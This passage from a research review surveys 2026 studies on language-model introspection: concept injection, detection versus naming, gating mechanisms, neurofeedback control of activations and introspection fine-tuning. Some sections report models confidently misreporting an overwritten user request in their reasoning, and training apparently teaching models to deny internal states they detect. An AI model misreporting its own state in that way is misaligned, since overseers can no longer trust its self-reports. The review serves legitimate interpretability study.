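- Wrong names appeared about 12 words into Qwen's answers, while correct ones came as late as 43 words in.

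Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect an anomaly and then guess its content. The guess is correct when the continuing injection has made the right word likely enough. This resembles Nisbett and Wilson's account, in which people may notice that something has affected them and then supply a plausible cause.

Even the detection rates partly reflect a bias towards saying yes. At many layers, Qwen was as likely to say that a different model had received an injection as to say that it had received one itself. At one of the better layers, it said 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands, and 16% of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported injected thoughts of its own more often than it made either of these claims, so the bias doesn't fully explain the result.

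In *Did I See It or Think It?*, Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues (2026) found a possible exception to the claim that naming is only guessing. They injected concepts into Google's Gemma 3 27B while showing it a blank grey picture. The model gave the exact word in 31% of trials when asked about injected thoughts, but in only 3% when asked for the first word that came to mind. So the injection alone did not usually make the model say the word. However, the second question may have prompted habitual answers that competed with the injected word. The same comparison was possible for four other models, and none showed this advantage.

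### Separate mechanisms for detecting and naming

Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, traced the process inside Gemma 3 27B. They found components, which they called gates, that normally push the model towards answering no. A very large number of earlier components each respond to particular kinds of change. An injection activates some of these, which together weaken the gates so that the model can answer yes.

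To test this, the researchers reset the leading gates to their normal values during an injection. Detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. They also made the model begin its answer with "Yes, I detect an injected thought" and measured how often it went on to name the right concept. Resetting the gates reduced the naming rate only from 58% to 46%, so most of the information needed for naming did not pass through these gates.

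A model that can detect an injected thought but not name it has an intermediate degree of access in Rozin's sense. The pattern for bread contains information about bread, which can affect almost anything the model writes. But the process that answers the question about injected thoughts seems to use little more than the fact that the pattern is out of place.

Correctly naming an injected pattern is weaker evidence that a model can access its internal states than it appears, because injecting a pattern for bread makes the model more likely to produce the word "bread" whether or not it has identified the pattern.

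Some information about the concept may reach the model's reports, though. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected one of nine concepts into the earlier part of a conversation with a 32-billion-weight Qwen model. The model's responses gave 0.61 bits of information about which concept it was, or 1.05 bits with a more informative prompt, whereas perfect identification would give about 3.17 bits (log₂ 9). Lederman and Mahowald reply that the injection may have made the right concept more probable without the model recognising it as an injected thought.

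### Unusual inputs and unusual activations

Singh and colleagues found that classifiers using only the input could match models on some tests of introspection. They accept that concept injection avoids this problem, because the text is the same with or without an injection and so gives no clue about whether one occurred. But they object that "my activations were altered" and "my state is unusual" are true on exactly the same trials, so a model could succeed by detecting anything odd.

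To separate these explanations, the researchers added trials in which they injected nothing but wrote in the prompt that the model was "obsessed with" a concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B, which had both detected injections better than chance, often classified these trials as injections too. When the researchers added an option for a manipulated prompt, the models still could not reliably distinguish it from an injection. Llama tended to choose injection, and Qwen no intervention.

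Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues found a similar confusion between injected concepts and pictures. Gemma 3 reported seeing the injected concept in a blank picture in 23% of trials at the strength that worked best, and in 51% at double that strength. When the picture did show an object, the model's success at reporting the injected concept fell from 35% to 3%. In other trials, the researchers injected concepts where the model processes a photograph, and up to 87% of its captions described objects that were not there.

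These results show that models are poor at telling where a state came from, but the models may still have access to the state itself. A prompt about being obsessed with bread also changes a model's activations, so "my state is unusual" may be true in both cases. Similarly, a person can feel dizzy without knowing whether the cause is an illness or a drug. Singh and colleagues accept that a system could monitor its states without knowing their source, and they do not claim that the models lack introspection.

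Their deeper objection concerns Lindsey's fourth criterion. A simple program could print "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceeded a certain size. Its reports could be accurate and would depend on the activations, but the program would not represent its own states as states. To show that a model does more than this, researchers would need evidence about how it produces its reports.

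### What later experiments answer

Some objections concern the yes-or-no question. Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026) found in *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* that this question is useless for at least one small model, Llama 3.1 8B. Injections increased the model's tendency to say yes by almost exactly the same amount whether the question was about injected thoughts or about whether people can breathe underwater. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two increases correlated at 0.999.

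Asking where an injection occurred avoids this bias. In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave models ten labelled words and injected a concept at one of them or at none. The model had to give the label of that word or answer "none". The researchers scored only the first word of the answer, so the model could not use its own output as a clue, and they did not need another model to judge the answer. Guessing among the ten positions would be right 10% of the time.

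| Model | Right position after an injection | "None" without an injection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 54% | 89% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44% | 63% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 66% | 88% |

The researchers kept the 300 concepts that each model had located best in earlier trials, so the figures in the middle column are higher than they would be for concepts in general. Llama also reported an injection in more than a third of the trials that had none.

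Zou and colleagues then looked at attention heads, the parts of a transformer that carry information from one word to another. One group of heads affected whether the model reported a position at all, and one or two heads in a later layer helped determine which position it reported. The researchers combined the first group's output from an injection at one position with the later heads' output from an injection at another, and the model usually reported the position from the later heads. When they reset the first group, the model tended to answer "none" even though the later heads still carried the position.

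This answers the objections about saying yes, about judges and about models reading their own output, and it provides some of the evidence about mechanisms that Singh and colleagues asked for. It does not answer the objection about anomalies, and Zou and colleagues don't think it needs to. They count detecting an anomaly in one's own activations as introspection if the report meets Lindsey's criteria, so the two groups disagree mostly about what the word should cover.

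Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, give a reason for caution in interpreting success at locating injections. At different points in the training of OLMo 3 32B, an open model, they compared the model's answers with a probe's on which of nine sentences had been altered. Early in training, the probe was right 98.3% of the time, while the model was at chance, 11.1%. By the end of the main phases of training, the probe was right 99.1% of the time and the model 89.6%. Before any training, when the weights were random, the probe was already right 37.2% of the time.

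An injection evidently leaves a trace that is easy to find, so a model can learn to report the injection's location without being able to examine much else. The injections in this comparison were also very large, at four times the usual size of the activations. Still, the early model is a good example of information that is present but inaccessible, because the probe could read the location from the model's activations long before the model could report it. This does not show that the model later used the same trace.

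### Whether models can control their activations on request

Neurofeedback tests a related ability. In the human version, the size of a circle on a screen depends on a score calculated from a person's brain activity, and the person tries to make the circle larger without knowing how the score is calculated. In the version for language models, researchers calculate a score from a model's activations and ask the model to raise it.

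An early experiment by Li Ji-An and colleagues seemed to show that models could detect their own internal states. They gave models example sentences with labels calculated from the models' activations, then asked for a new sentence with a particular label. But if the sentences with one label all describe kind actions, a model can succeed by writing about kindness, without detecting its activations. *In-Context Neurofeedback*, by Aoki and colleagues, prevented this by making the model repeat one sentence for 50 turns. After each turn, the model saw only a score, with no explanation of what it measured.

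In one version, the score rose as the model's activations became more positive in sentiment. In a second, it rose as they became more negative, and in a third it was random. A model with good control should have moved its activations in opposite directions in the first two versions. In the main example from four Llama and Qwen models, the activations became more positive in all three. The feedback had a small, inconsistent effect in some comparisons.

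*Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs* (Baldelli, Kozierok et al., 2026) tested both designs with newer models and 42 scores. When models could write their own sentences, Gemma 4 31B moved its scores by 24 points on a 100-point scale. Other models of similar ability moved Gemma's scores about as far by writing sentences for it, so Gemma's success is no evidence that it used its own activations to choose sentences.

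The researchers then supplied the same sentence as the model's reply on every turn, so that only its processing of the sentence could change. They measured control as

(real − random when told to raise the score) − (real − random when told to lower it)

where "real" and "random" are the model's scores after it has seen real or random feedback. If real feedback moved the score from 50 to 51 in the first case and from 50 to 49 in the second, the result would be 1 − (−1) = 2 points. Three of the ten models showed a consistent effect, of at most about 2 points. This meets the objection that models succeed only by choosing suitable text, but the control is very slight. Baldelli and colleagues do not claim that it is introspection, since a model could adjust its activations without being able to report anything about them.

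Models do better when the prompt names the target. Lindsey asked Claude models to copy a sentence while thinking about aquariums, and they represented aquariums more strongly than when told not to think about them. The word "aquariums" already connects the instruction to a pattern the model has, whereas in the neurofeedback tasks the model has to infer the connection from the scores.

### Whether training opens access or adds a skill

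Hahami and colleagues trained models to say which of ten sentences contained an injection. The accuracy of the smallest, Llama 1B, rose from 9.6% to 60.6%, averaged over injection layers and strengths. Training may have given the model's reports access to a signal that was already there, or it may have added a new detector for this one task.

The researchers also asked the models which of two sentences had received the stronger injection, a task they had not trained them to do. After training, Llama 1B's average accuracy rose from 30.2% to at most 52.2%. The researchers describe this as generalisation, but guessing would give 50%. At the best combination of layer and strength, accuracy rose from 49.9% to 100%, so some of the skill carried over under particular conditions. Training seems to have given the model, at most, narrow access to its internal states.

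Other evidence that models already have access to their internal states is stronger. Macar and colleagues trained only one fixed pattern, which they added to Gemma's activations on every trial. Detection of concepts absent from the training rose by 75 percentage points, with no false alarms. One fixed pattern can hardly contain a detector for a hundred unfamiliar concepts, so it probably made an existing detector more effective. Removing the pattern that makes the model refuse requests also raised detection, from 10.8% to 63.8%, though false alarms rose to 7.3%. Ordinary training may teach models to deny having thoughts, even when they have detected something.

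Pearson-Vogel and colleagues changed no weights. Their Qwen model normally denied the injections, although its middle layers showed signs of detection that faded in the last few layers. When they added a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, the model's detection rate rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points. The document did not indicate which trials had injections, so it must have helped the model use information it already had, much as the first letter of a missing word can help a person recall it.

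The detector seems to come from training. Macar and colleagues examined OLMo 3.1 32B at several stages and found that it could not tell injections from control trials until developers had trained it to prefer better responses over worse ones. None of this training concerned injected thoughts, so the mechanism seems to have developed for another purpose. Models can then use it to report injections, which is close to what Rozin meant by preadaptation.

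### How an injected thought differs from ordinary knowledge

Models never encounter concept injection in ordinary use. An injected pattern is unrelated to the text and can be very strong. *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests* (2026) describes a less conspicuous change, in which researchers overwrote a model's representation of what the user had asked for. The models did not detect the change, and their written reasoning confidently misreported the request. The researchers suggest that an added concept stands out against the input, whereas the model has nothing to compare an overwritten representation of the input with. They tested open models with 7 to 32 billion weights, so larger ones might do better.

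A state can also affect a model's behaviour without the model reporting it. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) describes experiments in which an injected pattern for pain changed what a model did. A probe could read the pattern at the point where the model formed its answer, and the researchers could train the model to name it without error. But when they simply asked, the model's rate of reporting the pattern almost never exceeded the rate in matched control trials, and never by more than 2.2 percentage points. The result shows that a model can learn to label a state it does not otherwise report, whether or not the pattern has anything to do with real pain.

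Ordinary knowledge is likely to be harder to detect than either kind of injection. When a model writes "big brown box", whatever determines the order of the adjectives is working normally, so a mechanism that responds to anomalies would not detect it. The same is true of the method Claude 3.5 Haiku uses to add 36 and 59. To report that method correctly, a model would need access to how a normal calculation works, which it could lack even if it detected every injected thought.
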